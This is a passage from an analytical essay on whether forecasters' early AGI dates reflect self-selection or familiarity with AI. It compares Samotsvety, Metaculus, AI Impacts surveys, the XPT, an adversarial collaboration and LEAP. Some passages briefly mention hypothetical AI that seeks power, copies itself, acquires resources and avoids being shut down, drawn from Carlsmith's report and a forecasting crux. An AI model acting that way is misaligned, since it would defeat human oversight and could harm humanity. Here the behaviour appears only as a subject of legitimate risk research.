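The estimates are rough because Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling, so the figure for all eleven is based on nine people and the figure for the five on three. If both forecasts dropped from the eleven came from the five, the remaining nine were those three plus the other six, who would then have given 35% for AGI within 20 years and 32% for takeover. If he dropped other people's forecasts, the six's figures could be different again.

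Members' views on risk differed more by background than their timelines did. The six gave AI takeover about 3.7 times the odds that the five from outside EA gave it, but they gave AGI within 20 years only about 1.7 times the odds. The five were more confident, however, that AGI would arrive by 2100. They also gave a higher probability of transformative AI on a question that set aside earlier catastrophes, so less worry about a nuclear war or pandemic stopping AI development first may not fully explain their confidence.

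EA background explains even less of the disagreement with the superforecasters, who gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. If the probability that the five members from outside EA gave to the period between 2042 and 2100 is spread evenly, their forecast comes to about 51% by 2070. The forecast for all eleven was 52%, so removing the members with strong EA ties would have barely narrowed the gap.

The Metaculus crowd also forecast early AGI without estimating a high risk of catastrophe. A reader pointed out to Lifland in 2022 that Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's 25% for takeover. The real gap may be smaller, because the questions differed and some users joked that nobody would be around to lose points if the world ended. Still, the gap suggests that people can expect AGI early without sharing EA's level of concern.

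These findings are tentative because so few people took part, and chance could easily have produced the gaps on both AGI timing and takeover. Answers on AGI within 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%, so randomly dividing eleven people into groups of five and six would typically produce a gap of about 0.6 in average log odds. The estimated gap is 0.54. Answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so a random division would typically produce a gap of about 1.1. The estimated gap is 1.3.

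One forecaster could also have changed the result. If one of the three forecasts behind the 26% had been 40% instead of 26%, the pooled figure would have been 30%, close to the 32% for the whole group.

The test also doesn't cover selection unrelated to EA, and it cannot separate the views members held before joining from those they picked up in the group. To separate them, the founders would have needed to record each person's AGI forecast before inviting them.

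### Researchers invited because they had published

AI researchers can serve as a comparison group because they have technical knowledge but were not recruited through a forecasting group. The largest regular survey of them is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact from six leading publication venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

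The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the organisers paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part, so self-selection could still have been substantial. But 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they disliked the later questions.

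People who worry about AI risk were probably more likely to answer the survey. A handful wrote to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5%, so people with a particular interest in it did not produce that median.

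The organisers also compared response rates between groups. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's dates slightly earlier. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

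In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That January, Samotsvety's members had given similar dates, averaging 2026 for a 10% chance and 2041 for a 50% chance. An AI could probably pass the test they were forecasting without being able to do every human task. The researchers' 50% date was only about six years later, for a harder standard.

The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for HLMI moved from 2059 in 2022 to 2042 in the fourth survey. The 2059 date was, if anything, earlier than Samotsvety's forecast of September 2022, which reaches 50% in the late 2060s if we spread its probability evenly. On the HLMI question, people with technical knowledge gave early dates though no one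 in EA or a forecasting group had recruited them, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

The same survey also supports the opposite conclusion. AI Impacts asked some respondents when *full automation of labour* would arrive, defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median year was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 one. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in 2024 the researchers put these two milestones 56 years apart.

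The occupations question is also closer than the HLMI question to Samotsvety's September 2022 definition of AGI. The researchers gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2079, which is much closer to the XPT AI experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 than to Samotsvety's 32% by late 2042. Judged by this question, people who have technical knowledge but did not come through Samotsvety's recruitment tend to give late dates.

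Both results come from the same population, so they cannot show whether knowledge of AI leads people to forecast early dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations instead of relying on the HLMI date. For 2023, that would give a date between 2047 and 2116, a range too wide to rule out many forecasts.

Two other answers are just as hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. HLMI could do every task, including AI research, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. AI Impacts put most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, so few individuals may have contradicted themselves. But if the researchers had settled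 views, random samples of them should still have given roughly compatible answers.

Lifland gives such surveys little weight for this reason. He thinks most AI experts have incoherent opinions about very powerful AI because they do not see forecasting it as part of their job, and that many lack good judgment. He told a reader that he would lower his own forecast for AGI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first, from 80% to 70% if researchers' answers were reasonably consistent and averaged about 25% across different wordings. If their answers remained inconsistent, the average would have to be about 10%.

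He had good grounds for discounting the surveys. But published researchers are the largest group of technically informed people outside his community, and a forecaster who sets their views aside has to rely more on people he already shares a community with. That increases the risk of hearing a skewed set of arguments, even when each decision about whom to trust is reasonable.

### The same question put to volunteers

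A better test of self-selection is to compare two groups that answered the same question at about the same time. The AI Digest survey and the fourth AI Impacts survey both asked about HLMI around the end of 2024. The median forecast was 2030 among AI Digest's respondents and 2042 among the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

Most people in both samples had experience in AI, so the 12-year gap between their forecasts is hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge of the field. The AI Digest respondents came across a forecasting survey online and decided to enter it. AI Impacts found its respondents through their publications and told them little about the topic. People who expected AGI soon had more reason to answer the AI Digest survey, so this comparison favours the selection explanation.

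The AI Digest group's benchmark forecasts were fairly good, so it may still have known something the researchers did not. But the members who expected HLMI earliest forecast no better than the rest, which suggests that their early dates didn't come from whatever made the group accurate.

The researchers' date may also be somewhat later than the whole field would give. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited (10%) responded, and that AI Impacts removed the respondents it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

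Volunteers can give very different answers from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. When AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same question in 2023, the median was 5%.

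Some of that gap has other causes. The Harvard survey asked people to choose a range instead of writing a number, added a condition to the question, and took place more than two years later. Time probably explains only part of the gap, since the researchers' median had risen only to 10% by December 2024. The comparison is about risk, and the same bias would probably be smaller for timelines, because people who strongly fear AI may have more reason to attend an event than people who expect AGI early have to answer a forecasting question.

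The newest poll of researchers gives very early dates but has the same uncertainty. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much easier standard to meet than HLMI. The poll was online and had few respondents, so enthusiasm among those who chose to answer could account for much of the result.

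### Early dates on an open platform

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so a founder's choice of members cannot explain its early dates. Its users gave a 29% chance of AGI by 2030, close to Samotsvety's 31%, which suggests that Samotsvety's forecasts could have been about as early even if it had not chosen members by invitation.

Forecasters don't seem to have needed deep study to give early dates either. If Lifland was right that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report, at most 62 of the 314 people who answered the strong question had done so. About 157 of the 314 must have given dates at or before the median. Even if all 62 were among them, at least 95 of the 157, or three in five, had not done that much work.

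This weakens the idea that early dates come from long study of AI, but a milder familiarity explanation is still possible. Carlsmith's report is mainly about danger, and a user who has never opened it may still test every new model and know how quickly benchmark scores have risen. Such familiarity is common among people who enjoy AI forecasting, and it may be enough to make their forecasts earlier.

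But people who enjoy AI forecasting also select themselves on Metaculus, because users choose their questions. A person who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to keep updating a forecast about it. Todd's impression that the site's AI forecasters are unusually interested in AI fits this, though he had no survey of their interests to support it. Interest in AI also doesn't always mean expecting AGI soon, since a sceptic may forecast to correct what they see as hype.

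The users' forecasts aren't independent, either. Metaculus shows a community median, and people who have spent little time on a question have good reason to stay near it. A few hundred forecasts may therefore reflect far fewer independent judgments. If the first people to answer were AI enthusiasts, their view could have influenced later users with no strong opinion.

Metaculus could measure the effect of self-selection by asking a random sample of its accurate forecasters, including some who had never forecast on AI, to answer the AGI question before seeing the community median. If their dates were similar to the community's, self-selection by interest would explain little, while much later dates would suggest that the published median depended a good deal on who had chosen to answer.

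### Optimists who enter the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an older analysis, argues that people who are hopeful about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in AGI. Experts should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned just as much about AI.

The analysis used a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the typical AI researcher in other areas. Those other AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions dating from 2000 or later, so any bias they had would strongly affect the overall impression of expert opinion.

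AI Impacts treats these gaps as roughly the largest that selection could have caused, and expects the smaller, more selective group to account for most of the error. Suppose 100 researchers are right on average about when AGI will arrive. Ten who expect it unusually early become AGI researchers, and their average forecast is 20 years earlier than that of the other 90. For the overall average to be correct, the ten must be 18 years too early on average and the other 90 two years too late.

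If the same reasoning applies to forecasters, it matters a great deal whether selection caused the gap. Samotsvety is tiny compared with the whole population of skilled forecasters, so if its members differ from the rest only because people who expected AGI early joined, removing them hardly changes the average for everyone else. Almost all of the correction should then be made to Samotsvety's dates, and averaging them with the generalists' dates would still give a forecast that was too early. But this assumes that skilled forecasters as a whole are right on average, which is false if the familiarity explanation is correct.

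AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about AGI, and AI Impacts admits that this explanation is hard to rule out. Expertise explains less well why futurists, who presumably knew less about the technology, gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers. But only six of the futurists' predictions were made in 2000 or later, and AI Impacts calls the evidence unclear.

The idea that expert surveys over-represent optimistic researchers remains common in the literature, but much of its support comes from the same AI Impacts analysis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, lists the problem among the weaknesses of expert surveys but cites AI Impacts for it and adds no new measurement.

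*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar division among people who all understood the technology. It draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI which automates AI research would lead to explosive growth. Companies trying to build such systems would attract researchers who thought it possible. But company researchers could also see new models before outsiders did, so they may have had better evidence.

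## What happened when forecasters studied and debated AI

If generalists gave late dates because they knew too little about AI, studying it and debating specialists should have made their dates earlier. In 2022 and 2023, three projects had superforecasters do some studying and some debating. None had a control group. Two dealt mainly with the danger from AI, so most of the evidence about dates comes from side questions.

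### Debate inside the XPT

As participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT debated in teams, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI domain experts' dates grew by 35%. Hadshar found the same pattern on the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI. The superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the domain experts' spread tripled, though only five domain experts answered.

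A smaller spread means that the superforecasters agreed more with each other, but they could have agreed on a wrong date. After months of discussion, their median date was still 14 years later than the experts'. The tournament's reciprocal scoring may also have encouraged agreement, since forecasters who had just estimated the group's likely answer had some reason to give a similar one themselves.

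Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and worried about AI more than most of the others, doubted that the debate drew on much expertise. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. As far as he could tell, the experts had qualified by publishing something respectable on AI or on nuclear, climate or biological risks.

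McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, but his experience is plausible. The follow-up survey was answered by 23 AI domain experts, so at least that many took part, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI. Some of these experts probably worked on policy or risk. A superforecaster could easily have finished the tournament without discussing AGI dates with anyone who had trained a large model.

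The debate also lacked depth. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement, and he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

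McCluskey's main success was with a man who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and he began to think the problem might be solvable. The familiarity explanation predicts this kind of change. But this was only one person and one obstacle, and McCluskey suspected that the man had other doubts they never discussed.

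McCluskey also had trouble making his own case. He had the impression that the most general AI systems had gone from covering under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022, but he couldn't support it with solid evidence, so it gave a careful sceptic little reason to change their mind.

If McCluskey's experience was typical, the XPT was a weak test of the familiarity explanation, because most generalists never got the technical knowledge that was supposed to change their minds. It is better evidence that hearing the standard arguments isn't enough to persuade people, since the teams wrote those arguments down themselves. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't change many minds at first either. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them kept their forecasts.

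### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

The institute next had a smaller group spend much more time on AI alone, in an *adversarial collaboration*, where people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

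| | Sceptics (11) | Concerned (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | Domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics studied for more than twice as long as the concerned group but raised their estimated probability of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points. The two groups' relative changes were similar, with the sceptics' estimate rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. But many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun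 giving to AI risk after GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding. The choice of organisers didn't obviously favour the sceptics either. Staff at the grantmaker that funded the project and others in EA recommended the concerned participants, so any bias in the materials would more likely have been towards concern.

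The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the danger of AI but hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The project defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics thought an AI catastrophe this century almost impossible, but they gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did.

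That agreement is little help in telling whether they expected powerful AI soon, because 2100 is so far away. One person might expect powerful AI in the 2030s and another in the 2070s, and both could reasonably give it a 90% chance by 2100. There was a gap of 405 years on when AI would displace humans, but that question was about power over the world, which AI might gain long after it had learned to do most jobs. A commenter pointed out that the question could also cover humans willingly deferring to AI advisers, and the institute agreed that the wording was highly imperfect.

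The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either side, so a sceptic who learned that AI was improving faster than expected would not have become much more worried, though the news might well have changed their AGI date.

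Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours each. The hours they did spend gave no sign of it, but nobody has tried 1,000. The project also recruited people from the two ends of the debate, who are probably harder to persuade than a superforecaster with no fixed view.

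Some of the project's other findings fit the selection explanation. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more reliably and communicated more by email, and they suggest that personality may be related to people's views of AI. They gave no personality tests, so this is only a guess, but people would have habits of mind like these before they studied machine learning.

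Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute's preferred explanation is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new information. Relying on peers in this way would also give forecasters whose peers expect AGI early a continuing reason to expect it early themselves.

Two of the sceptics were domain experts. One of them has argued publicly that AGI able to automate people's jobs has only a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. He and his co-author multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, including that no pandemic or severe depression derails progress. Ten probabilities averaging 58% multiply to 0.4%, and they would have to average 79% to reach 10%. He and his co-author acknowledge that almost any list of ten conditions will produce low odds, so their figure depends heavily on the decision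 to split the question into so many parts.

### Superforecasters read Carlsmith's report

In the third project, superforecasters studied the same report on power-seeking AI that most of Samotsvety had read. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, worked at Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report and forecast the arrival of AGI. Open Philanthropy also funded the adversarial collaboration.

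In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and where other superforecasters could add forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.

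| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
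| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, as estimated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

On the first premise, the only one about dates, the superforecasters were already close to Carlsmith's 65% in September, before ChatGPT, perhaps because they had just read his estimate. By May they were well above it. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters in May and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three, the results are 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters thus thought the conditions for trouble were twice as likely as he did, but that trouble was about 50 times less likely to follow from them.

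As in the adversarial collaboration, the disagreement was mostly about what AI would do after it arrived. Neither Carlsmith nor his reviewers were easily persuaded. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat towards their views, but not heavily, because he did not find their written arguments convincing.

Good Judgment labelled ten of the 21 original reviewers as AI experts. The experts' median for the first premise was 75% and the non-experts' was 60%. The difference is in the direction the familiarity explanation predicts, but it is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The experts ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the non-experts from 5% to 90%. Seven of the ten experts gave at least 60%, and so did seven of the eleven non-experts.

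The experts were also no more worried about the outcome. Their median probability that all six premises were true was about 0.15%, compared with 0.35% among the eight non-experts who gave a single figure.

### The same report, different dates

By May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The Future Fund's interest in AGI prompted their question, which used the same target years as the fund's prize. The question therefore probably used an economic definition similar to the one in Samotsvety's September 2022 survey and the XPT follow-up.

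| Forecasters | Date of forecast | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety (11) | September 2022 | 32% | About 52%, interpolated | 73% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | May 2023 | 12% | 40% | 60% |
| XPT superforecasters (78) | November 2022 to February 2023 | – | 13% | – |

The superforecasters in the Carlsmith project thought AGI by 2070 was three times as likely as the XPT superforecasters did. If the definitions match, their estimate was more than two-thirds of the way from the XPT figure to Samotsvety's. This is the best sign so far that generalists forecast earlier dates after they study AI.

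Studying AI may not explain the difference, though. The XPT respondents were answering one of many questions in an unpaid survey, while the reviewers had a long report to assess and a team to argue with. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, after the XPT survey closed and before Good Judgment's final round. Ten of the 21 original reviewers were labelled AI experts, so they were not a typical group of generalists. Nobody published the reviewers' AGI dates from before they read the report, so we can't tell how many already expected AGI earlier than other superforecasters did.

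The September reviews give a rough idea of how much the later events mattered. In May, the group gave a 40% probability to AGI by 2070 and 80% to Carlsmith's first premise, though Carlsmith wasn't sure that the two definitions justified such a large gap. If the same two-to-one ratio held in September, before ChatGPT and any group discussion, the reviewers would have given AGI by 2070 a probability of about 34%. That is still far above 13%, which suggests that the timing explains only part of the difference, and that the reading, the extra effort or the choice of reviewers explains the rest.

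The comparison with Samotsvety supports the familiarity explanation less well. In September 2022 both groups had strong forecasters who had read the same report, and similar shares of them knew something about AI, roughly five of eleven at Samotsvety and ten of 21 at Good Judgment, though the two organisations may have meant different things by expertise. Samotsvety gave AGI by late 2042 a 32% chance, while Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it only 12%, even after eight more months of fast progress. The five Samotsvety members from outside EA gave 26%, still more than twice Good Judgment's figure.

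Samotsvety doesn't appear to have studied the report more thoroughly than Good Judgment's reviewers, who had to write reviews of it. Samotsvety members who were short of time skimmed it or watched a presentation instead. If reading the report led forecasters to predict early dates, the reviewers should have predicted them too.

The groups disagreed even more about the danger. If AGI arrived by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, while Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of one from losing control of AGI at 6%. Samotsvety's question also covered other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, but that small difference is hardly enough to explain a sixfold gap.

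### A few weeks of reading and years in the field

A defender of the familiarity explanation can reply that none of this gave forecasters real technical familiarity, which takes years of following machine learning. A generalist would not learn why larger models keep improving from Carlsmith's report or the adversarial collaboration. When Samotsvety raised its forecasts in January 2023, its members cited their own use of the latest systems, and reading can't replace that experience.

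The reply is a good reason not to treat these projects as refutations. Eighty hours is two working weeks, and nobody would expect a superforecaster to understand a foreign country's politics as well as a specialist in that time. But the reply also weakens the case for trusting Samotsvety's forecasts. If generalists can't gain the relevant understanding from a few weeks with Carlsmith's report, then Samotsvety's members can't have gained it that way either, and their early dates must have come from something they already knew or believed.

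People with longer experience provide a partial check on whether familiarity with AI raises forecasts. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment called AI experts presumably knew more than a few weeks of reading could teach, but their answers on Carlsmith's first premise were only slightly higher than the non-experts'. In the XPT survey, AI domain experts were likewise only a little above the superforecasters on AGI by 2070. Both gaps are in the expected direction but much smaller than the gap between Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters. Years of hands-on work might still have a larger effect than these comparisons show.

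### What a randomised test would need

To separate the explanations, an organiser would have to recruit forecasters with strong records without mentioning AI, privately record when each one expects AGI, and then assign them to groups at random. One group would spend several months learning how AI systems work, using new models and following research. A second would spend the same hours on an unrelated technology, so that extra effort and the passage of time affected both groups equally. A third could join regular discussions with forecasters who expect AGI early but get no technical training, which would show how much of any change came from talking with those forecasters rather than from learning about AI.

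People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later would both have to approve the course materials, or the course might only measure how persuasive the materials were. The organiser would also need to use the same definition of AGI before and after the course, test what participants had learned, and score them on AI questions that resolved within a year. If the course made people's AGI dates earlier without making their forecasts more accurate, that would suggest persuasion more than understanding. The results would have to include everyone assigned to the course, even those who dropped out, because people who find AI unconvincing may be the first to leave.

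None of the three projects was large enough to detect a moderate effect. If forecasters' median dates have a standard deviation of 25 years, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/10)², or 98, people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-year shift with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With eleven people in each group, as in the adversarial collaboration, the shift would have to be about 30 years to have the same chance of being detected.

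Adjusting for the AGI date each person forecast at the start would reduce the number of people needed. If starting and final dates had a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment would remove about half the variation in final dates, and 50 people per group would be enough. Three groups would then need 150 skilled forecasters, nearly twice the number of superforecasters the XPT recruited, and each would have to spend months on the project instead of weeks.

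## How the groups have revised their dates since 2023

As the familiarity explanation predicts, generalist superforecasters have moved towards the early dates since 2022, and by spring 2026 their dates were slightly earlier than an expert panel's. But the AI-focused forecasters with dates on record also revised their forecasts. Most shifted to earlier dates until the start of 2025, to later ones during that year, and to earlier ones again in 2026.

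### Superforecasters and experts in spring 2026

The newest dates from generalists come from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

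Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this agreement if it happened. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These are partly forecasts of other people's opinions, because a panel can be slow to accept that a definition has been met, or can accept it too easily.

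The two years also leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, which makes them earlier than ordinary medians. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance given eventual agreement reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Experts gave 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, so linear interpolation puts their overall median at about 2057. The superforecasters' overall median would be about 2054 if their answers were spread out in the same way. Both figures are rough because the median 80% and the median year may come from different people.

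In the XPT, superforecasters gave 2060 for advanced AI and experts gave 2046, so the order of the two groups has since reversed. The experts' date also seems to have moved 11 years later, to 2057, but the institute surveyed different people about a different test. Few experts can have moved their own forecasts later during a period of very fast progress.

The XPT's question about Nick Bostrom is a better starting point because it also depended on someone agreeing that AGI exists. The chance of agreement by each group's median year is half of LEAP's 80%, or 40%.

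| Whose agreement counts | Forecasters | Around 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom (2022) | Superforecasters | 20.5% by 2050 | 75% |
| Nick Bostrom (2022) | AI domain experts (5) | 46% by 2050 | 87% |
| Most LEAP panellists (2026) | Superforecasters | 40% by 2047 | 80% |
| Most LEAP panellists (2026) | Experts | 40% by 2050 | 80% |

On this comparison, superforecasters roughly doubled their probability for mid-century and barely changed it for the end of the century. They ended up close to where the XPT's AI experts had been in 2022. The familiarity explanation predicts this pattern, although the experts' 46% came from only five people.

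The superforecasters also expected faster progress in software than the experts or the public did. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often AI completes it. LEAP asked when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Even the 2028 date implied that progress would slow. AI could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. That works out to one doubling every 11 months to get there by mid-2028, or one every 21 months for the experts' date of 2030. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, Lifland's research group, estimated that the length of tasks AI could manage was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours by about March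 2027. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Changes of mind among the same people

Most comparisons over time mix changes of mind with changes in who answered. LEAP avoided this once, by repeating a question from its first wave in summer 2025. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

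Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" in the eighth.

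This is the clearest case of generalists moving towards specialists, although the question is about AI's impact, not the date of AGI. The shift in the averages was not uniform across participants. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

By the eighth wave, the superforecasters had been answering regular surveys about AI for most of a year. They had read background material, written out their reasons and seen questions about chips, robots and software. They were therefore less like generalists than the XPT participants had been, and their forecasts may have shifted because of this study as well as because of events. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, which suggests that seeing the headlines was not enough to change people's expectations much.

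### A slower outlook the winter before

A survey from a few months earlier shows superforecasters as more cautious than AI experts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants divided 100% among three descriptions of AI in 2030:

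- slow progress, in which AI assists people and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day
- moderate progress, in which it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can
- rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks

On average, superforecasters gave slow progress a probability of 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%, which leaves 42.4% for moderate progress. They gave rapid progress a lower probability than any other group did. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that superforecasters gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 55%, compared with 62% among AI experts.

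The seven-point difference is easy to reconcile with LEAP. All three scenarios include robots, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out, and they count an ability only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy, while LEAP's panel is broader. The survey also closed about two months before LEAP's eighth wave opened, so many answers came before the coding advances that led other forecasters to change their forecasts in early 2026. Someone who thinks rapid progress by 2030 is unlikely can still expect AGI in the 2040s.

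These superforecasters seem less cautious than their predecessors in the XPT. In 2022, superforecasters gave a median chance of 1% that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. The later group gave an average of 12.6% to the rapid scenario, which describes something at least as advanced. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the change, because one is a median and the other an average, and because the later group only had to judge which of three descriptions would fit best. Still, a typical forecaster who had kept to 1% would have had little reason to give the rapid scenario a substantial probability.

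The superforecasters were less willing to predict an economic transformation. Their median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, even though LEAP's superforecasters expect most panellists to agree in the late 2040s that AGI exists. If AI progressed rapidly by 2030, they expected growth of 4.0% in the late 2040s, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. Generalists may therefore have greatly revised their views on what AI will be able to do, but revised them less on its economic effects, where they disagreed most with Samotsvety in 2022.

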